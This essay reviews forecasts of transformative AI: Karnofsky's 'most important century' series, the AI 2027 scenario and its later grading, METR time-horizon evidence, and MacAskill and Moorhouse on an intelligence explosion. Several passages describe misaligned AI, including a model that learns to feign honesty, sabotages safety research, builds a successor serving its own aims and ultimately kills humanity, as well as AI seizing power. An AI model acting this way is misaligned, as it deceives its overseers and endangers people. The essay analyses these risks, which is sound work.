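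But growth has not accelerated in the last century or so, and the usual explanation is the demographic transition. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more minds. In the equation, B dropped to about zero.

### What PASTA would change

Karnofsky thinks AI could repair the broken link. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he coins the name PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to mean AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. It could be one system or many specialised ones, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors and others allocating the work. If extra output can fund more AIs that do research, more output again leads to more minds, and B can rise above zero.

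Karnofsky assumes less capable AI than Good did, because PASTA needs only to match people at research, including research on how to build more PASTA cheaply. The explosion would come from how many copies run and how fast. Today's computers help with research but do not start the loop, because people still have to do the remaining steps and the number of people grows slowly.

The loop also has to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues express this condition as r above 1, but they apply it to AI research, while Karnofsky applies it to the whole economy. His definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up would be. A system could automate every human research task and still accelerate science only modestly if most research time goes into something other than human work.

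PASTA might also have aims of its own. Developers train modern AI systems by trial and error, rewarding results without knowing much about how the system reaches them. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a system is rewarded whenever its work happens to increase its supply of electricity, and it begins to pursue electricity for its own sake. Its developers do not notice until it is powerful. A large population of such systems might outwit people or build better weapons. Karnofsky therefore thinks PASTA would make the century important whether it goes well or badly.

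### What economic history can support

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation and fitted it to estimates of world output over many millennia. The fitted model gave a 50% chance that output would explode before 2047. Curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a line to the previous two thousand years of world population and announced, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman points out that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

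Davidson (2021), another Open Philanthropy researcher, made a more theoretical case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100. He noted that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000. The feedback loop and the demographic transition can together explain both facts. Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed the report, found it inspiring but wrote in *Comments on GWP Growth* that answers to such questions are "necessarily tentative, speculative and uncertain".

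Garfinkel doubted that the historical record shows any such loop. He examined the hypothesis, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of agriculture to the twentieth century. Garfinkel thought ten thousand years of history was too varied for an equation with a few stable parameters. Growth may instead have come in separate eras, each with its own pace, or it may have been irregular within some rough upper limit.

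Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above 0 gives accelerating growth. But he conceded that when he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high, with a p-value of about 0.1. He also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. He called the data so bad that "it's not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight" than verbal debate.

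In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that his conclusion would hold even if Garfinkel's account of history is correct. If growth came in separate eras, each era was much faster than the last, and another may follow. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from the earlier transitions and concluded that the world economy could enter an era in which it doubles every two weeks or less. Two or three transitions are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Karnofsky grants that the eras need not follow a pattern.

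The historical record therefore supports Karnofsky only weakly. Growth rates have changed enormously before, so today's rate is not a law of nature, but this history can't show that AI will change them again. For that claim he depends on the growth models, which predict explosive growth only if AI can replace people almost completely.

### The last few percent

Karnofsky considers the assumption of full automation the weakest point in his series. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asks what would happen if AI could do 99% of the work of research but could not run the experiments, or could run them but not obtain regulatory approval. The remaining 1% might hold back the rest.

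How much the steps AI can't speed up hold back a project depends on how long they take, not how many there are. If a 100-day project includes one day of human work that can't be sped up, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project 100 times faster. If 50 of the days are spent waiting for cells to grow, the same AI could only double the speed. Medicine may be closer to the second case and mathematics to the first.

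Karnofsky answers that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to make ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Each of these would help produce more of the others, and the resulting energy and computing power could transform the world. But he admits that he has not shown in detail how AI could do even this without waiting for people or experiments. Factories and mines also take time to build, which would slow the process further.

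Economists tend to approach the question by asking what is scarce. In his published lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says that land was the bottleneck for most of history, while people were replaceable. The Industrial Revolution made human labour the scarce factor, and AI could end that by making labour reproducible. He thinks growth might then rise dramatically, while wages would rise until automation reached some threshold and then collapse. This supports Karnofsky's mechanism, but something else would then limit growth, perhaps energy, raw materials or the time that experiments take.

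Later work has studied the loop in AI research, where the bottlenecks should be fewest. Chan and colleagues' 2026 estimates of r support what Karnofsky had to assume about the supply of ideas. However, their doubts about computing power and training time concern the same weakness he identified in 2021. The estimates also cover only AI research, so faster progress in AI is better supported than explosive growth across the whole economy. Karnofsky's argument requires that wider growth if machines are to fill the galaxy soon.

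### From a fast century to a permanent one

Explosive growth would make this the most important century only if its effects lasted. Karnofsky's main illustration is the "digital people" he describes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. A digital person is a computer simulation of a person that reacts to a virtual world just as the original would to the real one. Karnofsky assumes digital people would be conscious and deserve human rights. They could copy themselves, live at many times human speed and settle anywhere computers can run.

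Digital people could live under a government that nobody can remove. Whoever controls the software of a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take power. The same method could protect human rights forever. Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that how it begins could determine which.

Karnofsky later called this part of the series underdeveloped. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he writes that past dictators could not keep their societies fixed because they died, new generations replaced their subjects, they could not watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology might remove all these sources of change, but it would less clearly remove the threat of attack from outside, which critics on the blog Overcoming Bias had stressed. He replies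 that the first country to develop PASTA might gain a lead equivalent to centuries of research, that the great powers might divide up space by agreement, or that settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

He adds that a free society can choose lock-in at any time, but a locked-in society may never be able to reverse it. Over a long enough period, this makes lock-in the more likely outcome. But the argument holds only if somebody eventually gains enough control to make lock-in permanent, which is the point in dispute.

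Karnofsky says that even if lock-in is impossible, this century would offer the last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That would be momentous but fall short of the turning-point claim, because later generations could still undo what people decide now. This doesn't worry Karnofsky much, because he cares less about whether his title is literally true than about whether he has identified a badly neglected problem. A badly neglected problem need not be the most important of all time, so he can give up part of the turning-point claim and keep much of the passivity claim.

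### The forecasts of 2021

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based these estimates partly on a comparison with brains. No AI model had yet used even 1% as much computation as a human brain, but developers would soon be able to afford models of that size, and by 2100 they could perhaps afford as much computation as all animal brains in history had performed. Open Philanthropy reported that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance by 2100 of AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year.

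Karnofsky also cited a survey of AI researchers, but he later saw a problem with it. The survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but respondents may have pictured slightly less capable systems, which might leave the bottlenecks in place. Many forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, and *AI 2027* presented a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about three years of its publication. The earlier dates make his 2021 figures for AI capability look cautious, but they don't establish how much the economy would speed up.

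### Whether vigilance is a third option

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky advises readers who are convinced by his argument to take whatever actions are robustly good and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later, by learning about AI and policy, moving their careers towards relevant work and meeting others who share the concern. He warns them against rushing to "do something" and then moving on.

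Karnofsky holds back because many actions could do harm. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a Cold Takes post, he contrasts two views of the problem. People who emphasise caution fear that developers will rush and produce misaligned AI, or that rival powers will use advanced technology against one another. They want slower development and more cooperation between states. People who emphasise competition care most about who gets the technology first, and may want to speed up a country or company that they trust. They could therefore see starting a new AI company as a great help, while people who emphasise caution could see it as disastrous.

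Karnofsky takes both views seriously but expects people to overrate competition because it is exciting and lucrative. The choice between them depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, and specialists disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that AI systems would drastically worsen the future by not doing what people intended ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

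Vigilance of this kind differs from passivity because it takes effort and leaves a person able to do more later. It is what MacAskill calls investment or, more exactly, what Shlegeris describes as preparing for a particular event. But Karnofsky never says how anyone will know when "the time comes". Without a trigger for action, a vigilant person and a procrastinator may behave identically for years. The vigilant person could choose a trigger in advance, for instance by deciding what she will do once AI systems carry out most of the research at a leading company. Other people could then tell whether she had kept to her plan.

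Even the actions that Karnofsky considers robustly good can carry risk. They include research on AI safety and strategy, efforts to give governments better values, and spreading concern about AI. One of his examples of safety research is training AI systems on human feedback, which companies later used to turn language models into popular chatbots. This made the technology more profitable, whatever its effect on safety. Telling people that AI may decide the future of the galaxy can also persuade some of them to build it first, which is the reaction Karnofsky fears.

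Waiting for clarity made more sense under Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, which gave a nearly 90% chance of having at least 15 years to prepare. Someone who expects PASTA in three years has little time to retrain and may have to choose between caution and competition while still unsure. Waiting is also much easier for some than for others. A student can prepare without pushing AI development in either direction, but a government that wants to be vigilant needs information from companies and may have to pass a law to get it.

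Karnofsky combined vigilance about AI with work at a company developing it. By August 2025, he was a member of the technical staff at Anthropic, according to a summary of the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025). Someone could take such a job mainly out of caution, to make the company's systems safer, or mainly out of concern about competition, to help a trusted developer stay ahead.

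## AI 2027 and the test of a dated forecast

Karnofsky's forecast covered a century, while *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the draft to make it more engaging. They hoped that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right, and the dates of many of those predictions have now passed.

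Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had pointed to the same year in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He estimated that growing computing power and better algorithms were each multiplying the effective size of training runs by about three every year. If that continued, he argued, AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and huge numbers of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year. He concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *AI 2027* relies on much of the same mechanism, but in its story the race with China leads to disaster.

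### What the scenario predicts

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would be without them, and by January 2027 three times as fast. A month later China steals OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and narrows the company's lead.

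In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of its newest model, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. But the company can now quickly build training exercises for the skills its AI still lacks, such as choosing which experiment to run. Progress on algorithms reaches ten times the human pace in June and about fifty times in September.

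| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineers in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, at a level vastly above the best human | November 2027 |
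| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

By September the model has aims of its own. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can check honesty only in narrow areas, so the model learns to appear honest elsewhere. It plans to build a successor that serves those aims instead of the company's. Researchers find that adding random noise to the model improves its work on some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Their evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese project is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep racing or slow down.

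Lifland summarises both endings in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If the committee keeps racing, the AI builds its successor and spreads through the company and the government. In 2028 robots build more robots, and the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace that serves neither country. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, the company uses its few months' lead to work on a safer design, which happens to succeed. Even then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, power ends up by default with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

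Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors had tried to write a happy ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but could not think of one that seemed realistic. He also said that any specific detail was unlikely, and put the chance that AI would have the goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. It is therefore fairer to test the scenario on its pace and the order of its events than on its details.

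### How the authors arrived at 2027

The dates depend heavily on the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a doubling time of four and a half months. They then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central guess was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

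A simplified version of their sum shows which assumption matters most. With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes

20,000 / 0.25 = 80,000 ≈ 2^16.3

or a little over 16 doublings. At a steady four and a half months each, they take 73 months and end in spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only 37 months and end in spring 2028. On that second assumption even infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the length of horizon required hardly matters. The full model also adds time for making the coder fast and cheap, and subtracts time for the help AI gives to research along the way.

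Lifland gave the steady curve and the accelerating curve a 45% chance each. He argues that the curve must bend upwards eventually, because an AI that beats the best people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. He also thinks that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five. But this argument doesn't establish when the curve will bend. When Filan asked why it should happen in 2027 rather than 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. He had based the rate of acceleration mainly on his own sense of how much harder longer tasks are.

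A second method began with a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for each skill the benchmark left out, such as working with large codebases or without feedback. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder under this method was 2028. When Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for factors outside both models, their medians were 2030 and 2028 respectively. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

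The scenario is set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its most likely year can be well before its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, and that the team kept 2027 partly because it would be "annoying to change".

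Lifland revised both models within weeks, which pushed each of his medians two years later. The forecasters then found that their code exaggerated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. In one example, it gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error had made the median about nine months too early. A model that shifts this much shows that early dates are possible, but it isn't precise enough to support a particular month.

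### Why a date counts against waiting

Because preparation takes time, a dated warning about AI limits how long people can wait to act, while a general warning is compatible with almost any delay. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, a government that expects superintelligence in 2040 can begin as late as 2035, but one that expects it in 2030 should have begun in 2025. A short timescale also removes most of the benefit of MacAskill's patient investing, since money that earns 5% a year grows by only about 10% in two years.

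The scenario also shows why a late decision may be a poor one. By the time the committee meets, China has the stolen model, OpenBrain relies on an AI it can't trust, and a pause might give China the lead. Earlier security measures or an agreement with China would have left the committee with better options. The story and its two-month gap are invented, so the scenario illustrates the danger of waiting but can't prove it.

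People who expect a near date can also disagree about what to do with the time left. Aschenbrenner took 2027 as a reason to stay ahead, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider slowing down the better of their scenario's two branches.

### How the scenario has fared

Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. By then the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures included. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published the estimates behind the grades and admitted several misses.

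The forecast's errors are mostly about how people would respond. In the story, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and concentrates its computing power in one zone. The AI Futures Project concedes that this probably hasn't happened. Its largest error was to expect growing public concern about AI, which didn't rise in the survey it had chosen as a measure. The project also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but it judges that Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet keep out current AI agents. AI capability has stayed closer to the scenario than the reactions of governments, companies and voters have. This supports the claim that people are too passive about AI, though a less determined Chinese effort also makes the race less dangerous.

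AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, and is reached when a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

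The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They changed their minds because of new estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. These estimates are harder to interpret than the time horizons.

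### What the horizons can and cannot show

In the AXRP interview, Filan, who then worked at METR, put its latest 50% horizon at about 14 hours. He said the tests were close to saturation, meaning the best systems would soon pass too many of them for METR to tell how much further they could go. Estimates of longer horizons therefore have to come from new tests or extrapolation.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is

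167 / 16 ≈ 10.4 ≈ 2^3.38

times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a month after 3.38 × 4 ≈ 13.5 months. If it doubles every seven months, it takes 3.38 × 7 ≈ 23.7 months. Counting from April 2026, the dates are May 2027 and March 2028.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, so it leaves out both the acceleration Lifland expects and any slowdown. Lifland notes that investment, computing power and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates for many more years. The calculation also assumes that month-long tasks resemble the shorter software tasks that METR has tested. And a system with a one-month horizon would still fail at half of the month-long tasks, which may make it too unreliable for a company to let it do research unsupervised.

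The scenario needs much faster growth than either calculation gives. AI 2027 says that by March 2027 AI might complete tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability. Going from 16 hours to a single working year takes about seven doublings. At four months each, starting in April 2026, that would take 28 months, until August 2028, and the reliability would be only 50%. A steady trend at the faster rate is still alarming, but it doesn't lead to superintelligence in 2027.

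The type of task also matters. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can now often complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check. But at a 90% success rate, the time horizon is more like hours or days than months. A single time horizon can't describe a system that finishes some enormous projects and fails at some small ones.

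### How much AI speeds up AI research

The scenario depends on a feedback loop, so the most direct test is whether AI already makes AI research faster. Anthropic reports that AI writes over 80% of its code, but this doesn't show that research is faster, since code is only one input and people still have to decide what to build. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic employees estimated in surveys that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast in September 2025 and four times as fast in April 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean, and employees may overrate their own tools. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because the people who gained most from AI were less likely to take part.

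Kokotajlo turned such figures into a forecast. His central guess was that AI doubled coding speed and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. He also guessed that the gain over unaided work, which is the speed-up minus one, doubled every five months. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Separate extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement somewhat reassured the forecasters, but each method includes a guess about what level of coding speed, time horizon or revenue corresponds to an automated coder.

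The estimate that changed their minds in November came from METR, which assessed progress at Anthropic. METR judged that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario.

METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6. In the scenario, algorithms account for half of AI progress, and AI speeds up only that half. The low end therefore matches early 2026 in the story, and the high end matches March 2027, when OpenBrain automates coding. In the summer, the AI Futures Project had found that the speed-up of research was the measure furthest behind schedule. Research may have accelerated sharply since then,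 but such a large change within a few months also suggests that nobody can yet measure the speed-up well.

Other companies make similar claims with less evidence. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of the company's models. Both companies have commercial reasons to say this, and neither claim includes a rate that outsiders could check.

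The strongest contrary evidence comes from how companies use AI in their own work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers, while real research is messier. He finds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's tests suggest. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

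Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right, because they concern different companies. Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. AI might also double the pace of research by doing many short tasks well while people keep the long ones. That would make researchers more productive without leading to an automated researcher, and the speed-up would level off once AI had taken over the short tasks. To tell whether AI is only speeding up researchers or is becoming able to do research on its own, outsiders would need to know how long AI works at Anthropic without help, and whether that time is growing.

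### Forecasters who expect more time

Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. He thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible. He says that even a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate who still has to learn how a particular company or profession works, which could take six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

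AI could surpass human AI researchers in 2027 and still take until 2038 to have the effects Ord describes, so his date and the AI Futures Project's are not directly comparable. But Ord and the project do disagree about the feedback loop. Ord thinks much depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from trying small changes and keeping what works, which present systems may be able to do, or from rare new ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

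The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman takes the second view in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He grants that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery, including the algorithms that train them. But he compares this with research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks how a system that pursues goals set by people could have moved from Newton's physics to Einstein's. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make every kind of discovery, but a weaker reason to doubt the scenario's first steps. Those steps need AI to write code and run experiments better than people do, and the results would show which changes helped.

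### Acting without an agreed date

Ord argues that governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree on when transformative AI will arrive, even if their estimates differ by more than a decade, because uncertainty about the date doesn't justify planning only for the most convenient one. He thinks transformative AI within nine months is unlikely but can't rule it out. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He similarly thinks that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the decisive events come later.

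One of Ord's examples shows why people need to plan for both early and late arrival. Starting its own project would be pointless for Europe if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing Europe does if it is ten years away. Ord would have different people specialise in different timescales, so that society as a whole doesn't bet on one. An individual can then sensibly contribute by doing work that is useful only if AI arrives late. A government has more resources and less excuse for failing to prepare for early arrival.

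Preparing for early dates has a downside if the dates turn out wrong. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. If it doesn't, many readers will remember the year and forget the "might". A note added to *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year and that their medians were later, but the date is still in the title. The forecasters' next warning may then get less attention. People who acted on the date may lose more. Klainerman worries about young mathematicians who are already wondering whether to leave the field because of confident predictions that AI will surpass them.

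A missed date could also mean that the warning worked. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore describe something close to the default path, and if governments or companies slow development down, a later arrival won't refute them. This condition makes sense for a warning, but it also gives the project an excuse if it is wrong. To keep the test fair, the project would have to say in advance what would count as a deliberate slowdown and how much delay it could explain.

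Governments can rely less on a forecast's date by tying action to milestones. A law could require outside inspection once AI does a certain share of a company's research without help, whether that happens in 2027 or 2037. This would give Karnofsky's vigilant person a trigger for action, which Karnofsky never specified, and it would do little harm if the milestone came late. But somebody has to be able to tell when a company has reached it. METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and the companies hold most of the data on how they use AI. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity can be measured without a supply of harder tasks, but it doesn't directly show how much research a model can do. A government that prefers to wait for the milestone therefore has to start working on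 how to measure it now.

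## MacAskill and Moorhouse on decisions that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse separate the problems people should work on now from those that can wait until AI is good enough to help. They argue mainly against people who take superintelligence seriously but think the only problem that matters is alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. These people expect a misaligned superintelligence to take over and make every other problem irrelevant, and an aligned one to solve the other problems for us. If they are right, there is no harm in being passive about everything except alignment.

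### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

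If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would follow the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutions don't. It would be as if technology had developed at its usual pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

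To show that this could really happen, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's supply of researchers grows by at most 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continue, the number of AI systems that companies can run at that level of ability grows each year by a factor of

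10 × 2.5 = 25

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Measured by doubling time, it grows roughly 80 times faster, since AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every 18 years. The difference is still very large, but it transforms research only once AI can do nearly all the thinking involved. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades and consider it fairly likely within years.

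They then estimate how much research effort a tenfold acceleration would take, using a standard model of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. A is in the denominator because each advance makes the next one harder to find. To raise the growth rate tenfold at once, S has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep it there while ideas get harder to find, S then has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years the total increase is

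21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000 to allow for experiments and equipment that thinking can't replace. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and AI never accelerates its own development. The research effort AI contributes still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. At one point they say ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their table. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if there is no agreement to slow AI down.

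The cautious scenario's apparently large margin for error depends on the shape of the model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, in which researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth to only 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration, and that figure leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They admit that the case is then no longer clear.

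MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that average progress could reach a century's worth even if some fields hardly moved. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people might still not know what a good diet is, because the ideal trial would take 70 years. Averaging across fields makes the figure easier to reach but the thought experiment less frightening, since people had to build and test bombs and rockets.

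Physical change on that scale would need what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. Running it might cost $25,000 a year, so it pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner spends the proceeds on more robots, their number can double at about that pace. This calculation holds only while robots are scarce, because the price of their work would fall as their number grew. It also assumes that robots can do the job, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

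An industrial explosion could also shift power between countries. Authoritarian states might outgrow democracies if they reinvested more of their output or ignored environmental rules. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think faster technology alone would create most of the problems that concern them.

### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between human extinction and the best possible outcome. The definition covers more than existential risk. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would count, and so could a development that mattered only for the next few decades.

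Some of this work can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, searching for them today achieves little, except for patients who need a drug before then. Nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late in the explosion, so a few experts working on them is enough for now. The reasoning resembles MacAskill's earlier case for leaving resources to better-informed successors, but here the successors are machines and may be only years away.

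Decisions about who controls the first powerful AI systems can't wait for superintelligence to help, because people may use those systems to seize power before it arrives. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, who can desert him. Obedient AI systems could replace them without being superintelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover is easier if the AI is helping people who already have some power. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it.

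Some precautions against this are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one of them wins, it has no reason to share. Similarly, almost all Americans might now support rules that stop a small group from taking over the government, but people who later expect to belong to that group will resist the rules.

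A deal of this kind appeals only to those who value their first share of resources more than any later share. An ideologue who wants to remake the whole world may prefer to gamble. The deal also becomes less attractive to a country that thinks it is winning, so the chance to make a deal could disappear well before superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible.

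Space may not become a problem until late, but it has to be dealt with early. Nobody can settle other stars yet, but accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first could keep it indefinitely. Within the solar system, Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country to move its industry into space could come to dominate the others without a war.

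The Outer Space Treaty has lasted for nearly 60 years almost unchanged, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027, based mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. They want at least a temporary ban on missions beyond the solar system that lack broad international consent. Countries would have to adopt the ban early to keep the question of who should own the stars open until superintelligence could help answer it. A country with a decisive lead could break the ban, but a clear violation would give other countries a reason to intervene while they still could.

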